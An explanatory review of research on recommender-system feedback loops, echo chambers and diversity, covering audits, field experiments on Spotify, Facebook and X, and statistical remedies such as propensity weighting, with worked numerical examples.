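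amplification = (appearances in partisan feeds + 1) / (appearances in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

An author who appears nine times in left-leaning feeds and four times in balanced feeds has an amplification of (9 + 1)/(4 + 1) − 1, or 100%. Across nearly ten million posts, both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw more of authors on their own side and less of authors on the other. Posts by a few very popular authors made up a large share of every feed, most of all for right-leaning accounts. Accounts that followed nobody saw feeds that leaned right.

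Ye and colleagues' audit measures personalisation but not a feedback loop. Their test accounts never liked, replied or followed anyone new, because the researchers wanted to keep such loops out of the results. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the algorithmic and chronological timelines of real users. According to Ye and colleagues, the algorithmic timeline contained better-quality news that agreed less with users' politics. The two results can both be true, because Ye and colleagues' accounts followed only political sources and their study covered only recommendations from strangers, while real users also follow friends, hobbies and football clubs.

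### Films, songs and shopping

In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, published in 2014, Nguyen and colleagues followed 1,405 users of the film site MovieLens. They described each film by how strongly it matched a long list of tags, such as "dark comedy", and measured diversity as the average distance between a user's films. The films that the site recommended and the films that users watched both became slightly less diverse over time. The decline in the diversity of films watched was smaller among users who took the recommendations than among those who ignored them.

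This matches the simulations, in which individual diversity also fell among shoppers who never followed a recommendation. People may start with a varied set of films they have already seen and then settle into favourites. But users who take recommendations may be more curious to begin with, which would produce the same result even if the recommender had no effect.

Anderson and colleagues came to a less favourable result for music in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). They analysed more than 100 million listeners. Their method places each song in an abstract space where songs that people play together are close, then takes the average direction of everything a person plays. The person's score is

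average of cos(angle between a song and the person's average direction)

with songs played more often counting for more. Someone who plays only near-identical songs scores close to 1. Someone who divides their time equally between two styles at right angles to each other scores 0.71.

On Spotify, listening that came from recommendations was less diverse than listening that people started themselves. As some people's tastes broadened over time, they used recommendations less. More varied listeners were also more likely to stay with Spotify and to start paying for it, so a recommender that narrowed listening could harm the company in the long run. The direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who already wants an hour of similar background music may choose an automatic playlist for that reason. In a randomised test, recommendations worked better for people with narrow tastes, which is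 another possible reason for the difference in diversity.

In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020), Ge and colleagues used five months of records from 86,192 Taobao shoppers to compare people who often clicked on recommendations with people who mostly ignored them. They grouped shoppers by interests at the start and end of that period and checked how well the groups held together. Among those who followed recommendations, interests measured by clicks showed signs of reinforcement, and the items they were offered became less varied. The pattern was weaker for purchases.

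Ge and colleagues use "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure to similar items strengthens a person's interests. This definition doesn't involve opinions, so their result is about the narrowing of an individual's interests. The difference between clicks and purchases matters for the feedback loop because clicking is free and partly reflects what happens to be on the screen, while buying requires paying. A recommender trained on clicks therefore learns from the behaviour that its own choices influence most. Six years later, Fan and colleagues still found that Taobao's video feed contained few categories that a user hadn't seen recently.

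### Political news on Facebook

The largest study of political exposure, *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023), used Facebook's aggregated records of 208 million US users around the 2020 election. It compared three sets of political news: everything a user's friends, Pages and groups had posted; the part that appeared in the user's feed after ranking; and the part the user clicked on, liked or shared.

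They measured segregation as the average conservative share of the audience for the stories conservatives read, minus the same average for the stories liberals read. For example, if two news stories each have 100 readers, the first with 80 conservatives and 20 liberals and the second with the reverse, the average conservative reads a story whose audience is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% conservative. For the average liberal, the figure is 32%, so segregation is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. It would be 0 if every story had an evenly mixed audience, and 1 if no story had readers from both sides.

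Segregation was high in what users could have seen, higher in what the feed showed them, and highest in what they engaged with. Material from Pages and groups was more segregated than material from friends. Conservatives were almost the only readers of a sizeable body of news, and liberals had no equivalent. That body of news included most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated false.

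This is good evidence that people on the two sides saw different political news. The stages only roughly separate the algorithm's contribution (the increase from the first to the second) from the user's (the increase from the second to the third). Facebook ranked posts by predicting each person's reactions from past ones, so users' earlier choices already affected the second stage. Recommendations had also led some people to join the groups and follow the Pages that determined the first stage.

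### A feed at odds with its users' values

A feedback loop can also show people more of what they disagree with. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, these users installed a browser extension that recorded their algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

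The participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring, achievement and independence of thought. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much expressing each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would be promoted to the For You feed. X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that expressed values such as obeying rules, national security and tradition, and less likely to promote those that expressed caring or concern for others.

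To compare this with what users cared about, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. Posts the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15, which means they tended slightly to express values people ranked low.

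| Posts compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the person | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the person | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the person | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second, preregistered study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch therefore seems reliable for Democrats, but for Republicans it is close to zero and may not exist.

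Epstein and colleagues base their explanation on the last row. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking one post and a 2% chance of angrily replying to another. At the maximum weight, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.54 against 0.30. If the user does reply, the system has another example to learn from, predicts more replies to similar posts, and shows the user more of those posts.

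This is a full feedback loop, since users reply to the posts the feed selects and the next version learns from those replies. But it isn't an echo chamber, because it shows people views they reject. Posts from the accounts users choose to follow come closer to an echo chamber than the posts the algorithm selects. The algorithm's mix of opinion may still be unhealthy, since the opposing posts a person sees may be only the ones most likely to start a quarrel.

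The evidence for the mismatch is much stronger than the evidence for the loop. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded from 149 people, about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They observed each feed only once, so they couldn't see whether it changed after someone replied, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data suggest another possible cause of the mismatch. Posts that drew many reactions across X tended to fit Republicans' values better. A ranker that learned from everyone's reactions could promote such posts to Democrats even if no Democrat replied to one.

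An earlier study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), supports the idea that what users engage with differs from what they prefer. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their algorithmic and chronological timelines. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and they were less likely to prefer the political posts it selected, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. These findings don't show whether a feed changes people's opinions, but in an experiment described by Nature Asia (2026), X's algorithmic feed made users' policy priorities more conservative.

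*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), from the news site 404 Media, reports that X did not reply to a request for comment. Nikita Bier, whom the site describes as X's former head of product, responded in a post on X. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". According to Bier, predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and in the previous month X had multiplied their weight by 15 when the post came from a friend, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

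Bier said that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, which supports the researchers' explanation, but his statement came without published data. The participants' feeds date from 2024, so the study can't show whether the change worked, but repeating the study on the present feed would show this.

### Why reviews of echo-chamber research disagree

In Hartmann and colleagues' review, studies of who connects with whom usually found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of what people see across all their sources usually didn't. Terren and Borge-Bravo found an even sharper division in their 2021 review of 55 studies. Every study with clear evidence of echo chambers on social media used records of online behaviour, and every study that found no evidence relied on what people said about themselves.

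Epstein and colleagues' data show how this can happen. They applied all three kinds of measure to the same people, and each measure alone could have led to a different conclusion. The accounts participants followed broadly shared their values (0.30), but the algorithm promoted content that opposed those values (−0.15). Both Democrats (0.03) and Republicans (0.16) thought the algorithm promoted content closer to their own values than it actually did.

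Each measure has limits. A map of who follows whom doesn't record which posts appear on the screen, and people may follow opponents to argue with them. Records from one platform leave out television, newspapers and conversations, so a person with a one-sided feed may still get a mix of news overall. Surveys can cover all of these sources, but people remember their media use poorly.

Self-reports sometimes agree with the records. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feed had moved towards their own side, which is consistent with the results from the test accounts. The sample was 55% Republican and not representative of the country, and people's impressions of a feed may depend on how well their party is doing.

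### Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choice

Suppose political videos rise from 10% to 40% of what someone watches over six months. An election may have caught the person's interest and led the recommender to offer more politics, or the recommender may have offered more politics first and the person watched what was there. Both would leave the same log. Recording the person for longer doesn't help, because after the first round, recommendations and choices influence each other.

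Comparing people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them, as the MovieLens and Taobao studies did, raises a different problem because people choose which group they end up in. Researchers can match the groups on age or past activity, but not on curiosity, boredom or anything else the platform doesn't record.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite panel studies in which people who watched radical videos on YouTube also tended to visit sites with similar content, and in which such viewing didn't increase, on average, over time or during a session. These findings make prior interest a more plausible explanation for the viewing, but they don't rule out an effect of recommendations on a minority, or an effect that occurred before the records began.

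Test accounts avoid the problem by fixing the choices in advance, but they measure how the platform responds to a script. The effect on a person also depends on what that person does with the recommendations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes another criticism, that a recommender reflects preferences learned from all its users. If it sends a new account towards angry political videos, that may be because millions of people watched them. Whether this counts as amplification depends on the feed used for comparison, and a test account can't show what feed those millions would have chosen for themselves.

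To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers need two groups of real people who are alike on average but get different feeds. Random assignment can produce such groups.

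## Randomised experiments on feeds and recommendations

A randomised experiment assigns feeds to users by chance. Suppose a platform tosses a coin for each of 10,000 users and turns on personalised recommendations for those who get heads. The two groups will have nearly equal numbers of curious people and committed partisans, and will also be similar in traits that nobody recorded. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the recommendations caused the difference.

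People in both groups still choose what to click, and those choices are part of the result. But they did not choose their group, unlike the people in the MovieLens and Taobao studies. Some participants ignore their assignment, so researchers usually compare the groups as originally assigned, because excluding people who switched back would reintroduce self-selection.

A null result means that any difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and how small that is depends on the number of people. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much people differ from one another. With n people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error is about

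1.96 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, which is 0.04 with 5,000 people per group and 0.16 with 300. Surveying people before the experiment as well as after it can reduce the margin.

### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify tested a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of its app's home page. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed the two-week trial in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. The trial covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Roughly half saw podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

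Personalised suggestions raised the average number of podcasts played by 29%. The increase came from a 36% rise in the number of people who played at least one podcast. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure individual diversity, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which for one person is

H = −Σ s_c × ln(s_c)

where s_c is the share of the person's podcast listening in category c, such as comedy or news. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and news scores 0.69.

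Among people who played anything, the average diversity score was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. This comparison may be biased despite random assignment, because personalisation affected who listened at all. Newcomers who tried a single podcast could have lowered the average even if nobody else's listening changed. When people who played nothing are scored as 0, the average is 21% higher with personalisation, because more people listened.

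Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group. They had to predict who these people were from their age, gender and length of membership. They found a fall of 0.07, about a tenth of the gap between listening to one category and dividing time equally between two. Some of the fall could come from how producers label podcasts, since one play of a podcast with three labels counts towards three categories.

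Collective diversity rose. Listeners' mixes of categories differed about 6% more from one another, and the Gini coefficient for plays of the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Personalisation therefore narrowed individuals' listening but spread the audience more evenly over the catalogue, the reverse of the diversity paradox.

The suggestions also increased plays from other parts of the app, such as search, by 10% and made those plays slightly less varied. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared. Spotify briefly removed the shelf and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the data can't show what several months of different suggestions would have done. The trial also didn't include a feedback loop, because Spotify had chosen all the suggestions in advance and did not update them.

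### Shopping with and without recommendations

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017; journal version 2019), Lee and Hosanagar analysed an experiment in which the recommender was retrained. In August 2013, a large retailer tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks, with 1,138,238 visitors. About 77% saw no recommendations. The others saw a panel on each product page. One version showed what people who had viewed the product had also viewed, and the other showed what people who had bought it had also bought.

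The software retrained every three days, so purchases that followed a recommendation could affect later recommendations. This loop was weaker than it would be after a full launch, because the training data came from the whole site, where most visitors saw no panel.

Both versions concentrated sales. The table shows the result for the version that used purchases. A subcategory here is a group of similar products, such as speakers.

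| Share of purchases | No recommendations | Recommendations from purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories | 81.5% | 84.0% |

Less popular products lost market share but still sold more than they would have without recommendations. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 120, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 8.4%.

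The effect on individual diversity was unclear. Average scores moved slightly towards more variety, but the change could have been due to chance, and most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, too few to measure how varied their shopping was. People did seem to explore more of the shop with recommendations, though many explored the same parts. Each of the top five subcategories shared buyers with an average of 52 other subcategories when people saw the purchase-based panel, compared with 36 without recommendations.

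### How the results compare with the simulations

The retail result agrees with the simulations on collective diversity. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted that recommendations could lead each shopper to new products while leading everyone to the same ones. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations of Amazon shoppers, most recommenders also made sales more concentrated. The real increase in concentration was modest compared with the largest simulated increases, but the retailer's customers could ignore the panel, and most did not see it.

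Spotify's result was in the opposite direction to Lee and Hosanagar's. Holtz and colleagues suggest this is because the two experiments differed in their algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The measures can't fully explain the difference, because the Gini coefficient, which Lee and Hosanagar also used, fell on Spotify.

A more likely reason is that the comparison groups saw different things. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of hits, which concentrates listening about as strongly as any recommender could. The same personalised system could therefore make consumption more concentrated than it would be with no recommendations, but less concentrated than with a bestseller list. Predictions from a simulation that compares a recommender with unaided choice apply only to the comparison with no recommendations.

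The evidence on individual diversity is mixed. Holtz and colleagues cite another field experiment, on a news site, in which personalisation narrowed what individuals read, including in sections the site did not personalise. None of this tests the steady decline over 24 months that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated, since the Spotify and retail trials each lasted two weeks.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

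Other experiments tested whether feeds change attitudes. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users in several ways.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change over three months.

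The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of them could have opposite effects. Extra misinformation might harden people's opinions while fewer insults soften them. The null result therefore applies only to the combined changes, and particular kinds of post may still matter.

A second experiment removed most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. According to a summary by Scimex, this cut political news by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but it had made up only 2.6% of the average feed. People knew less about the news as a result, and their polarisation did not significantly change.

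Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea most directly, by showing people less from sources that shared their politics. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that this did not change political attitudes either. The experiment is good evidence that showing adults fewer like-minded posts during a campaign doesn't quickly moderate them. It is weaker evidence about how they formed their views, since earlier feeds might already have helped to shape them.

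### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between the two feeds, the researchers paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

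Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analysed these groups separately. Among the chronological users, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who did not, to measure the effect of turning the algorithm on. Among the ranked-feed users, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who did not, to measure the effect of turning it off.

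| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

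A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range of opinion past about 5% of other people. Among those who had the algorithm turned on, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common in this group, at 41% compared with 33%.

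Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, while turning it off had no significant effects. A small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects from turning it off, because that comparison had three times as many participants. If turning the algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined measure of opinions would have fallen by 0.12. Based on the reported figures, the true change was between about −0.03 and +0.06.

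### Why turning it off did not reverse the shift

Some participants ran software that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one point higher in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also contained more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11%, compared with 27%).

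People who had the algorithm turned on started following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Those who had it turned off kept following the same accounts as before. Because a chronological feed contains posts from followed accounts, it still shows posts from accounts that users found through the ranked feed.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. These feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts among people who had switched to the ranked feed than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. No such difference existed before the experiment. The final recordings came from only 599 people across all groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

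The ranker influences whom people follow, and the followed accounts then determine much of what any later feed can show, so this feedback loop persists after the algorithm is turned off. It could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had already used ranked feeds before the researchers turned them off. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment that did reduce political polarisation, in which people left Facebook altogether and so lost the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

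But new follows are probably not the only way the algorithm changed opinions. Turning it on raised the share of people following any conservative account from 8% to 12%, a smaller change than the shift in views of Zelensky. Posts the algorithm recommended from other accounts could also have changed opinions directly.

The groups that started on different feeds may also react differently. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control over one's feed. A better test would turn the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then turn it off for a random half of them.

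The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. The results also may not apply to other periods, because X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump a year later and X has since replaced its ranking system.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching the whole algorithm on or off doesn't show which part of it causes an effect. Some researchers instead use imitation platforms, where they control every post, but Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the results as inconclusive and warn that they may not carry over to real platforms. A newer method changes one part of a real feed without needing the platform's cooperation. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends it to a server for reordering and displays the new version a few seconds later.

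*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used this method on X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

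The study, which 1,256 people completed, had three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of changed feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

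| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% range for that effect | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

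Piccardi and colleagues liken the shifts in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in dislike between the US parties. This comparison makes the effects sound more certain than they are, since both uncertainty ranges come close to zero. Still, two separate experiments produced effects in the expected directions, which is better evidence than either alone.

The effects were surprisingly similar in size, given that the extension pushed down about 85 hostile posts per person per day in the first experiment and inserted only 11 in the second. Perhaps adding a few posts that attack the other side from the reader's own point of view has more influence than pushing down many ordinary ones. The margins of error are also wide enough that the true effects may be quite different in size.

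The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, so they are less likely to have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered to please the researchers. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly.

Because the researchers controlled the ranking, the experiment is evidence that hostile posts affect feelings, but not that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile. To have that effect, the algorithm would also have to show more of these posts than some alternative feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore show people more hostile posts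 just by showing them more political posts of every kind.

### Is the time too short?

Many critics of null results argue that attitudes change slowly and that no experiment has lasted long enough to detect the change. Stray and colleagues ran the longest test so far, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For up to six months from September 2024, a browser extension either applied one of five alternative rankings to all three sites or left the feeds unchanged.

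Two of the rankings moved up posts that expressed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about each side. The fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

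Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Average active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. People reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Effects on the rest of the researchers' ten main outcomes, including support for partisan violence, were not significant.

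The effect on polarisation is tiny and only just passed the usual test for significance. With ten outcomes, there is a fair chance that at least one would pass by luck. The final survey got only 3,739 responses, although the people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

Six months of a different feed did not have a much larger effect than the seven days in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, although it should have if influence accumulated steadily. The comparison is loose because the rankings were different and the extension did not affect phones, where people could still see their usual feeds. But it is evidence against the idea that null results would become large effects if experiments ran a few months longer.

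The small size of the effect Stray and colleagues found also helps reconcile their study with the one on X. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning the algorithm on changed partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 standard deviations, with a range of roughly −0.04 to +0.03. An effect that small would fit inside this range and go undetected.

Even a long experiment can't remove the effects of earlier use. Somebody who has used a ranked feed for ten years keeps the accounts, groups and opinions acquired in that time after switching to a chronological feed. Randomly assigning half of new users to each kind of feed from their first day on a platform would come closer to measuring the full effect of ranking.

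### Facebook's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection to the Facebook experiment. After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud, which reduced misinformation in the comparison group's ranked feed. Guess and colleagues did not account for this when they reported that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content.

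Suppose, as an invented example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 3% of both the ranked feed and the chronological feed. If emergency measures cut this to 2% in the ranked feed, an experiment run at that time would make Facebook's algorithm appear to protect people from misinformation, when only the temporary measures do.

The objection is strong for the finding about exposure but matters less for attitudes, because Facebook introduced these measures after the vote, so they did not cover the whole study. Turning off the algorithm on X in 2023 didn't change attitudes either, so Facebook's measures aren't needed to explain the lack of change. But they do make it harder to apply the 2020 findings to an ordinary year, and they show that a platform can change what an experiment is testing while it is running. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done this during their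 experiment without their knowledge.

### Effects that reach both groups

An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds relies on the assumption that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone in the other group, which is often false on a social network. If a calmer feed leads someone to write fewer angry replies, their friends in the comparison group also see fewer angry replies. Both groups then change, so the difference between them understates the effect.

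If a new ranking directly makes its users 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, and also improves conversations in a way that makes everyone 3 degrees warmer, the treated group rises by 5 degrees and the comparison group by 3. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 degrees, although a launch for all users would produce at least 5. With only a few thousand participants among millions of users, conversations would barely change, so the experiment would miss almost all of the effect of better conversations.

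In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) applies this reasoning to the people who write posts. He argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, and that people learn which posts spread. Over time, they write more of what the ranking rewards, which changes the posts available to everyone. Ranking could therefore seriously harm the overall supply of information even if it has little or no effect on individual readers.

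The argument identifies a gap in the experiments. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have spent years learning which posts a ranked feed promotes. An experiment on readers holds the supply of posts nearly constant, so it can't measure how ranking changes that supply.

*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a related loop in which users' reactions determine a post's visibility, which then affects later reactions. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation and polarisation. Like the other mathematical models, it doesn't show how strong the loop is on a real platform.

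Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to write different posts. That is plausible but untested. Creators might instead learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive even though they aren't.

To measure how ranking affects what people post, a platform could stop counting angry reactions when ranking posts by a random half of its creators, then compare what the two halves write over the next year. To capture effects on readers and creators together, it would need to change the ranking for entire regions or loosely connected communities, chosen at random. Precision would then be limited by the number of communities, not the number of users. With 50 communities in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.4 times the standard deviation across communities,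 even if millions of people took part.

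## Tests of technical remedies

Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for studies that tested remedies for bias with the feedback loop running, either over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Only 24 qualified. Fourteen used simulations, seven used live tests and three used both. Seven of the ten studies with live tests measured performance, such as click rates, but not fairness. Most research on remedies leaves out the feedback loop. In a survey of popularity bias that they cite, 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model.

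### Why a fixed dataset can mislead

In a test on a fixed dataset, engineers train the recommender once, apply the remedy and inspect the resulting lists. They don't see how people would respond to those lists, or what the next version would learn from those responses.

Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues simulated a social network that suggests new connections to its members (*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, 2022). Of its 1,000 members, 65% belonged to a majority group, whose members started with about 30% more connections on average. A suggestion was more likely to succeed if the person receiving it had a large network, or if the two people were similar or had connections in common.

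Without a remedy, the majority group got 75.5% of the exposure in the suggestions, and its lead in connections grew from 30% to 60% over 2,500 steps. The researchers then required the system to give both groups exposure in proportion to their size. The majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, close to the target of 65%, so the remedy would have passed a one-off test. But the gap in average network size still grew, though more slowly. The average minority member ended with about two more connections than without the remedy.

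Equal exposure did not close the gap because majority members asked for suggestions more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. A second remedy equalised the expected number of connections instead of exposure. It worked as intended for the people the system suggested, but majority members still gained 68.7% of new connections overall because they continued to use the system more often.

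Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler version as an urn model. If a suggestion from a member's own group succeeds 80% of the time and one from the other group succeeds 20% of the time, minority members, who are 35% of the network, end up with 32.5% of all connections without a remedy and 33.3% with equal exposure. The remedy removes about a third of the shortfall, however long it runs. De Pasquale and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that no fairness remedy helps everywhere, because the right choice depends on how the system's feedback works.

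A fixed dataset can also make a useful remedy look bad. *NEXT* (2026), which describes a video recommender that uses a model trained on images and text, notes that the usual offline scores reward a system for repeating what people watched before. These scores count a good suggestion as a mistake if the old system never made it.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Propensity weighting corrects the data instead of the recommendations. It keeps every record, but a click counts for more if the system was unlikely to show the item. For each item,

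estimated clicks if everyone saw it = sum over its clicks of (1 / propensity)

The table gives an invented example with 100 users.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Users who saw it | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks | 9 | 2 |
| Estimated clicks if all 100 users saw it | 10 | 20 |
| Effect of one stray click on the estimate | +1.1 | +10 |

Raw clicks favour A by 9 to 2, but the weighted estimates favour B by 20 to 10. Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. A single accidental click on B raises its estimate by half. The typical chance error is about 3 clicks for A and 13 for B, so these data barely support the conclusion that B is better. Engineers can cap the weights to reduce this noise. With a cap of 5, a stray click on B adds only 5, but B's estimate falls to 10, which erases its lead over A.

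In this example, dividing clicks by showings would give the same answer. Weighting becomes necessary when the system is more likely to show an item to some people than to others. Suppose half of 100 listeners are jazz fans, and the system shows a jazz song to fans with a probability of 0.8 and to everyone else with a probability of 0.2. If half of the fans and a tenth of the others click when they see the song, it gets 20 clicks from 40 fans and 1 click from 10 others, a rate of 42%. The weighted estimate is 20/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 30 clicks, which is the number the song would get if all 100 listeners saw it.

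The method needs accurate propensities. If a system always shows the highest-scoring items, each item has a propensity of 1 or 0 for a given user, so the shown items all get the same weight and the others provide no data to weight. Engineers therefore have to add some randomness to the ranking and log the probability that each item is shown.

### Causal adjustment over several rounds

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) extended propensity weighting to a system that retrains repeatedly. In the paper's model, earlier data can influence the next recommendations only through the system's current estimates of users' tastes, so it is enough to weight each record using the probability of that recommendation under the estimates at the time.

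Many recommenders never suggest the same item to a person twice. If a user rates a film in round 3, for example, its propensity for that user is 0 in rounds 4 to 10. The method uses the round 3 rating in place of the missing observations in those later rounds. This works only if the user would have given the same rating later, if recommendations to one person don't affect other people's ratings in the same round, and if the system had some chance of recommending every item to every user at some point.

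The researchers tested the method only in simulations. In one, its mean squared error was 1.82, compared with 2.00 without correction and 1.90 for the best earlier method. The feedback loop was mild because the system was only ten times as likely to show a user one of their top 100 items as any other unseen item. Most items on a real platform have a far smaller chance of reaching a given user, so the weights would be larger and noisier.

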